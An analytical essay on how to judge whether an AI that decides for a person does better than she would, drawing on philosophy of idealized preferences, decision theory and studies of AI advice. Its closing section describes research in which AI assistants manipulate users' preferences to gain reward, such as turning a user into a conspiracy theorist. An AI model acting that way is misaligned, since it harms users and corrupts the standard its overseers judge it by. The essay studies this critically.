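A better reply bases the adviser's authority on Dana's own doubts. *Ideal Decisions* quotes Railton's observation that people who wonder whether something they desire is really good for them typically feel that they know too little or haven't thought about it well enough. Someone in that position already wants to hear from a better-informed version of herself. Dana+ then has authority to the extent that Dana would accept the changes that turn her into Dana+. Dana would gladly learn the true rents in the city, but she might well refuse to take on a hundred lifetimes of other people's memories. If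 she would refuse, an AI couldn't claim to be choosing by her lights because it followed the wishes of a self who had those memories.

### Where reflection ends depends on how it goes

Dana could accept every change and still end up with different preferences depending on how she reflected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would say before reading it that the book would corrupt her, but afterwards that it had opened her eyes, which makes it hard to say whether her ideal reflection should include reading it.

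Carlsmith thinks the problem would not arise for a robot whose programmers had written its goals in one identifiable place. We could give the robot more knowledge, leave its goals alone and see what it did. People's desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and reflection is supposed to make them consistent. If a person's values are defined as whatever reflection produces, nobody can check whether reflection preserved them.

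Carlsmith considers several ways to pick the right process of reflection and finds problems with each. Knowing all the facts would not tell Dana how to settle a conflict between loyalty and ambition, even though full information looks like a neutral requirement. Her present attitudes could determine how she should reflect, but she may be torn about that as well, or may favour a process that locks in her current errors. We could instead use the process she would choose after ideal reflection, but we would first need to know what ideal reflection is. Her approval of a process after going through it also proves little, because successful brainwashing might leave her just as grateful.

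The most promising reply, which Carlsmith also considers, is to tolerate some disagreement. Suppose Dana could reflect in three ways that she finds equally reasonable, and they led to these scores out of 10:

| How Dana reflects | Moving | Staying | Gambling away her savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long talks with her family, then the facts about each job | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| The facts about each job, then long talks with her family | 6 | 5 | 0 |
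| A year alone before doing either | 8 | 5 | 1 |

If Dana would stay and the AI would move her, the authority cost is −2, +1 or +3, depending on the row, so we cannot say who chose better. If she would instead gamble away her savings and the AI would have her stay, the authority cost is positive in every row, between 4 and 7. An idealized-preference benchmark can therefore support an AI that warns people away from disasters without supporting one that chooses their careers.

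Carlsmith ends up treating the possible idealized selves as advisers a person can consult, none of whom already has the right answer. On his view, Dana partly creates her values by choosing. If she has not yet decided whether to be someone who stays, an AI that makes the choice for her cannot be reporting what she would really want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for aiming an AI at idealized preferences is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal combines the wishes of everyone alive, but it starts from an account of what one person wants.

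In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. This example only corrects a single mistake, but the method goes further when Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred's stated reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, since Fred wishes to be someone who would not want it.

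He then describes what can make a volition hard to act on:

- Spread is unpredictability. If Dana's reflection could go several ways depending on which friend she happened to call, her volition has a lot of spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree. At medium distance she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

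Yudkowsky thinks a human helping another should extrapolate the other's wishes only a short distance, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky exempts powerful AI from this rule. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it because he insisted would be little better than a murderer.

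Even so, he wants distance and spread to weaken the case for doing something much faster than they weaken the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, he writes, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the result becomes too chaotic, an AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

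Dana's misreading of the salary is a short-distance case, so an AI that tells her the right figure can expect her to agree. An AI that moves her to the city because she would be glad of it after years of growth relies on a medium-distance guess. Under Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, the AI would have to stop if she objected. He exempts genies because of a case where granting the wish would kill someone, and nothing in Dana's decision is like that.

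The proposal was tentative from the start. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in its own text, because his thinking had changed within two days. He also rejected starting with a separate AI process for each person's volition, because mistakes in the rules for how those volitions interact would become permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the plan for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

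### What developers ask of their models

AI companies use parts of this idea in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and that they should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them."

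This means a model should look beyond the literal request to what matters to people now. OpenAI does not tell the model to serve what would matter to them after full reflection. Another of OpenAI's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An AI would fit poorly with that value if it accepted the distant job against Dana's wishes because Dana+ would approve.

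The difficult cases lie between these two. Dana might tell her agent to decline the job when everything she has written for a year suggests that she wants to leave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case.

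Anthropic mentions reflection more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which treats a user's reliance on Claude as more acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Used this way, reflection limits the AI's influence. On reflection, Dana might be glad that Claude compared pension plans for her but regret letting it write every letter to her father.

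### The self-scoring problem

An AI that acts on idealized preferences has to estimate them, because Dana+ does not exist. If we then judge the AI's choices by the same estimate, they will look right even when the estimate is wrong.

Let S(x) be the AI's estimate of how highly Dana+ would rate option x. The AI picks the option with the highest S, so Dana's own pick can at best equal it. That is true of every decision, so it is also true on average:

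estimated authority cost = E[S(AI's pick) − S(person's pick)] ≥ 0

The result does not depend on the quality of the estimates. It would hold if S were a list of random numbers.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Dana has two options that Dana+ would value equally, so it makes no difference which she gets and the true authority cost is zero. The AI's estimates contain errors, e₁ and e₂, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dana always picks the first option. The AI picks whichever looks better, so:

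estimated authority cost = E[max(e₁, e₂) − e₁] = E[max(e₁, e₂)] = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

The e₁ term drops out because it averages zero. Half the time the AI agrees with Dana and estimates no gap. The other half, it estimates an average gap of about 1.13 in favour of its own choice, entirely because of error. On average, Dana therefore looks 0.56 worse than the AI, more than half the size of a typical error, even though she has lost nothing.

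The illusion grows with the number of options, because the AI has more chances to find one that it greatly overrates:

| Number of equally good options | How much worse Dana's fixed pick appears |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose Dana's option is better than the other by 1. The AI's errors will still lead it to prefer the other option about 24% of the time, and she would lose 1 each time if it chose for her, so the true authority cost is −0.24. The AI would estimate it at +0.20 and report that Dana loses by deciding for herself, when she would actually lose by letting the AI decide.

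Decision analysts call this general effect the optimizer's curse, and they usually correct for it by discounting high estimates. Setting the size of the discount requires comparing past estimates with the truth. Weather forecasters can do this daily, but it isn't possible for estimates of what Dana+ would want, because nobody can observe those preferences.

Even a well-calibrated AI may underrate Dana's judgment if she has information it lacks. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and only Dana can tell which. The AI reasonably rates both at 0.5 and expects that choosing for her would leave her no worse off. She would have picked the one worth 1 every time, so the true authority cost is −0.5. The AI should have treated her choice as evidence about her preferences.

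A second AI could score the first one's picks. In the example with two equally good options, a scorer with independent errors would correctly show an average gap of zero between the AI's picks and Dana's. But two models that learned from similar text are likely to share some errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, half of the false gap would remain, and Dana would still look 0.28 worse. Agreement between AI systems about what she would want on reflection is therefore weak evidence unless we know why they agree.

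### Asking people about their ideals

Researchers can at least ask people what they wish they wanted. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an algorithm recommends content based on those wishes. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a person's responses to other posts.

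In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 posts, and the models predicted their preferences for ten more. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. For instance, the ideal algorithm was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual algorithm was more likely to suggest a scandal about someone's paternity.

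Participants could choose to read the recommended article or one drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, so that the responses would not come only from people who had wanted it. All answers were on a seven-point scale except the choice of article and the price people would pay.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
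| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The actual-preference algorithm scored 0.50 higher than the ideal-preference algorithm on enjoyment but 0.71 lower on feeling better off. Both beat random articles on every measure. Companies that choose by clicks would keep the actual-preference algorithm, although people were willing to pay slightly more for the ideal-preference one and were somewhat more likely to come back to it.

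These results show that an AI can learn to serve people's ideals rather than their impulses, and that people notice when it does. They do not measure authority cost, because no group picked from the ten articles and then rated its own choice. The actual-preference algorithm is only a stand-in for what people would have chosen.

The participants also stated their ideals while looking at a headline, without full information or a year of reflection, so the experiment tests one ingredient of idealized preference, the wish to want something different. Some of the gain may also come from the wording. People who think they ought to read about personal finance are likely to say both that they would ideally read the article and that it made them better off. Khambatta and colleagues asked participants right after they finished reading, so we don't know whether anyone who read the tips later saved more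 money.

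## Welfare measures: how well the person's life goes

A welfare-measure benchmark scores each option by how well the person's life goes if she gets it. Khambatta and colleagues asked participants whether an article on personal finance had left them better off. A researcher using a welfare measure might instead check the participants' savings a year later. If Dana would earn $50,000 a year more in the distant city and B is salary, her decision to stay has an authority cost of $50,000 a year, whatever she thinks of the city.

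Salary is easy to check, but other welfare measures come much closer to Dana's own view of her life.

### What the person contributes to each measure

To score a life, someone has to set a standard for what counts as a good life. If several things count, someone also has to decide how much weight each gets. The person being scored may set the standard, only the weights, or neither.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What the person sets |
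|---|---|---|
| Income or wealth | Add up the money | Neither |
| Willingness to pay, consumer surplus | Find the most she would pay for something; for the surplus, subtract its price | The standard |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Multiply years of life by the quality of her health | Usually neither; the weights if she values the health states herself |
| Life-satisfaction scale | Ask her to rate her life as a whole | The standard |
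| Well-being index | Combine answers on mood, sleep, health and so on | Usually neither; the weights if the researchers ask her for them |
| List of goods or capabilities | Compare her life with the list | Usually neither; the weights if she ranks the items |

Income and a person's own valuation can both be measured in dollars, yet give opposite results. Suppose Dana would leave her family only for a raise of at least $60,000 a year. A job in the city pays $50,000 more, so moving would raise her income but leave her $10,000 a year worse off by her own valuation. She doesn't have to explain why living near her parents is worth that much to her. However, willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has, so it can make something look unimportant when a poor person badly needs it but can't offer much for it.

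Quality-adjusted life years combine the length of a life with its health. A year in full health has a weight of 1, and death has a weight of 0. To find the weight for a bad knee, researchers might ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the bad knee. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. Health agencies usually take these weights from surveys of the general public.

Suppose a patient can expect ten years with a bad knee, or eight years at a quality-of-life weight of 0.9 after a risky operation. The public gives life with a bad knee a weight of 0.7, so public weights favour the operation by 7.2 to 7.0. But if this patient would give up only one year in ten to be rid of the bad knee, her own weight for living with it is 0.9, and forgoing the operation scores 9.0. An AI using the public's weights would choose the wrong treatment for her, even if health was all she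 cared about.

Life-satisfaction scales leave more to the person's judgment. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) lists typical wordings, such as "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" Another version uses a ladder whose top rung is the best possible life "for you", so Dana decides what belongs at the top. She is rating her whole life, not the result of one decision.

Her ratings may still not show how much better one life is than another, which we need to know to work out the authority cost. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) includes a survey question that suggests a way to find out. Respondents imagine choosing between a treatment that would certainly leave their satisfaction at 8 out of 10 and one that would either raise it to 10 or lower it to 6.

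Suppose Dana would take the risky treatment only if it had at least an 80% chance of success. If we set the value of a 6 at 0 and the value of a 10 at 1, an 8 is worth 0.8 to her. The step from 6 to 8 is then worth four times as much as the step from 8 to 10. If an AI chose the treatment for her at even odds, her expected rating would still be 8, but the expected value by her own valuation would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

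Lists of goods deliberately judge Dana's life by a standard she doesn't set. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, includes health, friendship, play and planning one's own life. A woman who has learned to expect no education still scores low without one, which answers Sen's worry about people who adapt to having little. But using a standard people don't set also makes the list a poor guide to what is better by their own lights. If Dana has thought about play and doesn't care for it, she still scores lower without it.

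### How the weights change the answer

Suppose a researcher scores Dana's options from 0 to 10 on income, health and social ties, and everyone accepts the scores.

| | Income | Health | Social ties | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Moving | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Retraining | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

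If Dana stays and the AI would pick the move, the authority cost is about +0.7 with equal weights and −1.2 with a weight of 0.6 on social ties. The facts are the same in both columns. With weights of 0.45 on income, 0 on health and 0.55 on social ties, retraining scores highest at 7.0, followed by moving at 6.8 and staying at 6.75.

The effect of equal weights depends on how the researcher built the scales, so choosing them is not neutral. Suppose each point of income stands for $10,000 a year, so the scale stops at $100,000. If another researcher extends the scale to $200,000, each point stands for $20,000, and Dana's income scores fall by half, to 2 for staying, 4.5 for moving and 3.5 for retraining. With equal weights, staying now wins by 5.7 to 5.5. Dana's pay and the official weights are the same as before, but a dollar now counts for half as much against an evening with her parents.

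An AI company that reports better scores on a well-being index should publish the weights and scales, and show whether the result holds under reasonable changes to both. For a single user, a better option is to ask her how much of one component of well-being she would give up for more of another.

### A trial of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how people's well-being changed after an AI advised them. They recruited 2,302 British adults and had most of them talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about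 as readily as trivial advice.

The advice did not make people measurably better off than the controls. Right after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was slightly lower, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with a lasting benefit, but only one less than half the size of the initial difference.

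Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants who received personalised advice had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose advice was not personalised, but they did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

The well-being score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, social life and work. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to weight the answers by how closely they moved together, so the participants did not set the weights themselves. Someone who got a raise by following the AI's advice could have achieved exactly what she wanted without sleeping any better. But the weights probably don't explain the whole result, because the two groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked them directly whether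 the advice they followed had made them feel better.

The control group also spent 20 minutes talking about hobbies with a friendly chatbot, which often made suggestions, so the trial doesn't show how people fare without any AI help. Well-being returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had much lasting effect. A third group that talked to no AI would have been a better test.

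The trial also covered only one conversation, in one country, with a model OpenAI released in May 2024. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. Three weeks is also too short to judge many decisions about careers or relationships. For example, if Dana had taken part and accepted the job, she might not have moved by the time of the second survey.

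People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not. The same was true in the hobby group, so the difference may arise only because motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better. Luettgau and colleagues tested advice that participants were free to ignore, so the trial does not measure any harm from losing authority over their choices.

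### Financial advice and the model saver

Researchers can simulate the effects of financial advice over a whole lifetime. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests to an AI for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who consulted GPT-5.2 every year from the age of 22 and always followed its advice. Each simulated person used a request written by a respondent in similar circumstances.

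The economists compared the results with a life-cycle model, a standard account of how someone would ideally spread her spending over her life. Leaving aside details such as the risk of dying early, the model scores a life like this:

lifetime score = E[Σ βᵗ × cₜ^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)]

Here cₜ is spending in year t, β is patience and γ is aversion to risk. If β is 0.97, enjoyment next year counts 3% less than enjoyment now. The higher γ is, the faster extra spending loses its value as a person spends more. At a γ of 5.3, one of the study's estimates, an extra dollar is worth about 39 times as much to her in a year when she spends $30,000 as in one when she spends $60,000. She should therefore save in good years so that she can spend more in bad ones.

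The advice would improve on what people do, judged by the model's broad principles. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the AI's advice owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30.

The advice was weaker on finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and the AI's recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, though they had savings to draw on. In the model, spending barely fell. More than 98% of the AI's recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb, whereas almost nobody in the model withdrew so little.

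These comparisons use the preferences of an imaginary saver, and the model gives everyone the same patience and aversion to risk. For several comparisons, Choukhmane and colleagues used the values that best fitted the AI's own recommendations, so that the AI would not be penalized merely for being more cautious than a textbook assumes. This tests whether the advice is internally consistent, but the respondents might have wanted something else. According to a March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues also surveyed people's preferences about time and risk, which could be the basis for a more personal standard.

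The best-fitting value of β was 1.034, which would make enjoyment thirty years from now count about 2.7 times as much as enjoyment today. The economists consider this unrealistic. They suggest one explanation is "a form of paternalism", in which the AI recommends saving more than people need because people tend to fall short of their targets. If so, someone who follows the advice exactly would save too much by her own standard.

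Another explanation is that people want to leave money to their children. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that respondents rarely mentioned this. But the three requests together averaged fewer than 100 words, so people left out a lot that they care about.

The economists also wrote their own fuller prompt, which brought the advice closer to the model and lowered the estimate of β to 0.99. It told the AI about the person's finances and what to assume about taxes and investment returns. It also described the person as single, with no dependents and no interest in what happens to their wealth after death. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the AI the model's assumptions. A parent who wants to leave her daughter a house would get worse advice from this prompt, even if the advice scored higher.

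One 25-year-old respondent had about $80,000 saved and wanted to go out more, but found it hard to justify spending money. When the researchers put this request to the AI for a simulated person, it suggested putting a fixed amount into a separate account for fun every month. That seems a thoughtful answer to the request, but the life-cycle score can't reward it, because a dollar spent on a night out counts the same as a dollar spent on rent.

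Wealth can be an equally poor guide to whether advice suits the person. Simulated people who used requests written by women had 4.1% less wealth at 60 than those who used requests written by men, mainly because the AI recommended fewer shares. If the women wanted less risk, the advice may have served them well. But the AI also recommended slightly fewer shares when the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man", even though knowing her gender doesn't show how much risk a particular woman wants.

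In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane says that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks yet. He thinks the advice given to men and women should differ in some ways, because their life expectancy and income risks differ. But he thinks the field still needs an accepted account of how advice should vary.

### Whether people want any one thing

Happiness is another candidate for a single measure, and may seem a better one than money. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared what people thought would make them happier with what they thought they would choose. They gave people hypothetical choices, such as one between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. The two answers matched 83% of the time on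 average, but much less often in some scenarios.

An AI that always picked the option people expected to make them happiest would have gone against about one in six of their choices. Poor forecasting can't explain these mismatches, because people chose against their own forecasts. How they expected the options to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices. Some of the mismatches were probably careless answers, but people who answer both questions in a row may want to seem consistent, which would make the 83% too high.

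A researcher could respond by adding more items to the index and asking people for the weights. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), where about 4,600 Americans chose between combinations of aspects of well-being. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did family, health, security, values and freedom. These weights come from people's own preferences, but an average may not suit any particular person.

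In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had about 3,000 Americans compare whole lives instead of separate aspects of life. Participants read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships, hobbies and the manner of death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. In one sample story, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

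Two people who read the same pair of lives agreed on which was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, one person in five truly preferred the life the majority would turn down. An index that perfectly captured the majority's view would still rank the wrong life higher for that person.

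The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, and it agreed with people roughly two-thirds of the time. Giving it a respondent's age, gender and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, work and risk, did not meaningfully help. The model seems to have been good at predicting what Americans generally prefer but poor at predicting who would disagree.

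The model could also predict people's choices well and still give the wrong weight to parts of a life. When it reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better than when it answered at once, but it gave a longer life more than twice as much weight, relative to income, as people did. Without reasoning, the weight was about 45% higher than people's, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI can therefore pick the life most people want in most pairs and still give up too much of Dana's income for her health when the two conflict.

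An AI could ask Dana for her own weights, but her answers may not match her behaviour. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that people may say relationships matter more than income and still take the better-paid job. If Dana did that five years ago, an AI could infer a high weight on income from her career and a low one from what she says. It would need to know whether she thinks taking the job was a mistake before deciding which weight to believe.

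### What the measure leaves out

A person looks like a worse decision-maker than she is if the measure leaves out something she was trying to achieve. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) call this omitted-payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. In simulations, an algorithm that predicted defendants' behaviour could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But if the judges were also trying to prevent violent crime in particular, or to avoid racial disparities, a lower overall crime rate would not prove the algorithm's decisions were better.

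Kleinberg and colleagues checked for both and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This makes the case against the judges' decisions much stronger. They could check because the court data covered these outcomes and the law restricts what a judge should take into account. But Dana may care about anything when she chooses where to live, and much of what she cares about isn't recorded.

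The size of the bias is easy to write down. Let M be the part of Dana's aims that the measure covers and O the part it omits, so that her true score for an option is M + O. Then:

measured authority cost = true authority cost + E[O(person's pick) − O(AI's pick)]

If Dana always picks what is best for her overall and the AI always picks what is best on M, the measured authority cost is never negative, although the true authority cost is never positive. She looks worse than the AI whenever their scores on M differ, even though she has made no mistakes.

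Omitting social ties could reverse the sign of Dana's measured authority cost. Suppose her real weights are 0.2 for income, 0.2 for health and 0.6 for social ties, but the researcher has data only on income and health. These contribute 2.0 points to the score for staying and 3.2 to the score for moving, so if she stays, her measured authority cost is +1.2. Social ties contribute 5.4 points if she stays and 3.0 if she moves, so the true authority cost is −1.2. More accurate data on income and health would not correct the error, because it comes from leaving out social ties.

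Welfare measures can omit ordinary aims. The man in Project Deal who asked his agent not to haggle with his colleagues would look like a poor trader if only prices counted. Someone who holds more cash than the life-cycle model recommends may want to be able to help her brother at a day's notice. People may also value making decisions themselves, which few welfare measures record.

But a claim that the measure left out one of the person's aims needs evidence, just as a claim that the person made a mistake does, because anyone can defend a bad decision by inventing an aim. The employees who bought dominated health plans could say they feared sudden bills, but Bhargava and colleagues found that poor understanding of insurance explained their choices better.

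An AI that thinks Dana should move could show her its scores and ask what they leave out. If she says that her father is ill and that she has already turned down two jobs to be near him, the AI has probably been using the wrong measure. If she can't think of anything missing and starts looking at flats in the city, she may have been making a mistake by staying.

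## When the AI changes the preferences it is judged by

An AI that shows Dana its scores may change what she wants as well as learn it. If she cares more about pay after a month of discussing it with the AI, a benchmark based on her attitudes will favour moving more strongly than before, and the AI will have helped set the standard by which its own choice is judged.

An AI can change the preferences it is judged by on almost every benchmark. It can raise its match rate by persuading Dana to pick the options it predicted. The conversation that corrects her misreading of the salary may also make money seem more important to her. Her later ratings reflect the preferences she has by then, which the AI may have changed; participants in Kirk and colleagues' study grew more attached to the AI within a month. Full reflection starts from her present attitudes and can reach different conclusions, so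 an AI that changes those attitudes may also change her conclusions. A score based on income avoids this problem, but only because its standard doesn't come from her preferences.

An AI's choice can change a person's preferences even if the AI never tries to persuade them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. The effect may be weaker when an AI makes the choice for them.

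Suppose Dana scores staying (x) and moving to the city (y) out of 10. She prefers x now, but two years in the city would change what she cares about, and she would then prefer y. If she stayed, her preferences would not change.

| Who is judging | Staying (x) | Moving (y) | Authority cost if she would pick x and the AI picks y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana before the decision | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Dana two years after moving | 4 | 8 | +4 |
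| Dana two years after staying | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The AI's pick is worse by the standard Dana has before the move and better by the one she has after it. She needn't have made a mistake at either time, because she could weigh the same facts about pay and distance differently. Asking her later doesn't settle the matter, because she will be glad of her choice whether she moves or stays.

### People who change without an AI

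Long before AI, people changed their minds about how to live. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Her examples include becoming a parent and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say they love it, but they are judging by what they value as vampires. Paul argues that someone facing such a choice cannot know beforehand what her later self will value, so she can't choose by working out which life she would like more. Paul suggests she can instead choose based on whether she wants to find out who she would become.

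Critics reply that this is ordinary uncertainty. If seven in ten people like Dana rated moving 8 and the rest rated it 3, she could expect a rating of 6.5 without knowing what the new life was like. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer deciding from her own point of view. An AI with records of thousands of moves could forecast Dana's rating more accurately, but that wouldn't show why she should defer now to the person she would become.

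Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she should give weight to all her selves, much as a group gives weight to its members:

value of an option = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score)

Each option's future score comes from the self it would produce. If Dana counts only her present and future selves, staying is worth 7 whatever the weights, because both selves in that life score it 7. Her present self scores moving 5 and her future self would score it 8, so moving wins only if the future self gets more than two-thirds of the weight. If she also counts her past self, who at eighteen longed to leave and would have scored moving 9 and staying 3, the result can change. With weights of 0.2 for the past self and 0.4 for each of the others, moving wins by 7.0 to 6.2.

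But someone has to choose these weights, and Dana can only choose them as she is now. If she cares little about what she wanted at eighteen, she will give that self little weight and stay. So although the proposal is meant to keep her present self from deciding alone, that self may still do so by choosing the weights.

### When the AI can influence the person

Pettigrew's rule becomes riskier if an AI can affect which future self Dana will have. An AI optimizing for a high score could turn her into someone who is easy to please. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own aims become the user's wishes over many conversations.

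Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It ends up supporting her unhealthy eating, and she is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

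In the standard mathematical model of such an assistant, one fixed function scores everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the AI's action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give this step when in state θ.

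The same step can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times. The AI influences her if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

Their main example is Bob, whom the AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure −100, but after it changes him, he scores each further one +100. His total is therefore 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, while doing nothing scores 0 throughout. An AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

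Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases where the AI can permanently change a person from one state to another. If the changed person would on average give higher scores than the AI could ever get from the original one, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. For example, if upsetting the person loses the AI 1,000 points but then gains it one point a day, the gain exceeds the loss in the third year.

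Having an AI plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. It rules out slow manipulation, but it also makes the AI ignore long-term harm. An AI that looks only one step ahead would choose clickbait, because clickbait scores well at first and loses the user's trust later. Avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should aim for:

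| Definition | Whose standard counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in her early views, and may still change her |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and may still change her |
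| Constrained | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the AI may still move her away from it |
| Unambiguous | Every standard she could come to have must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

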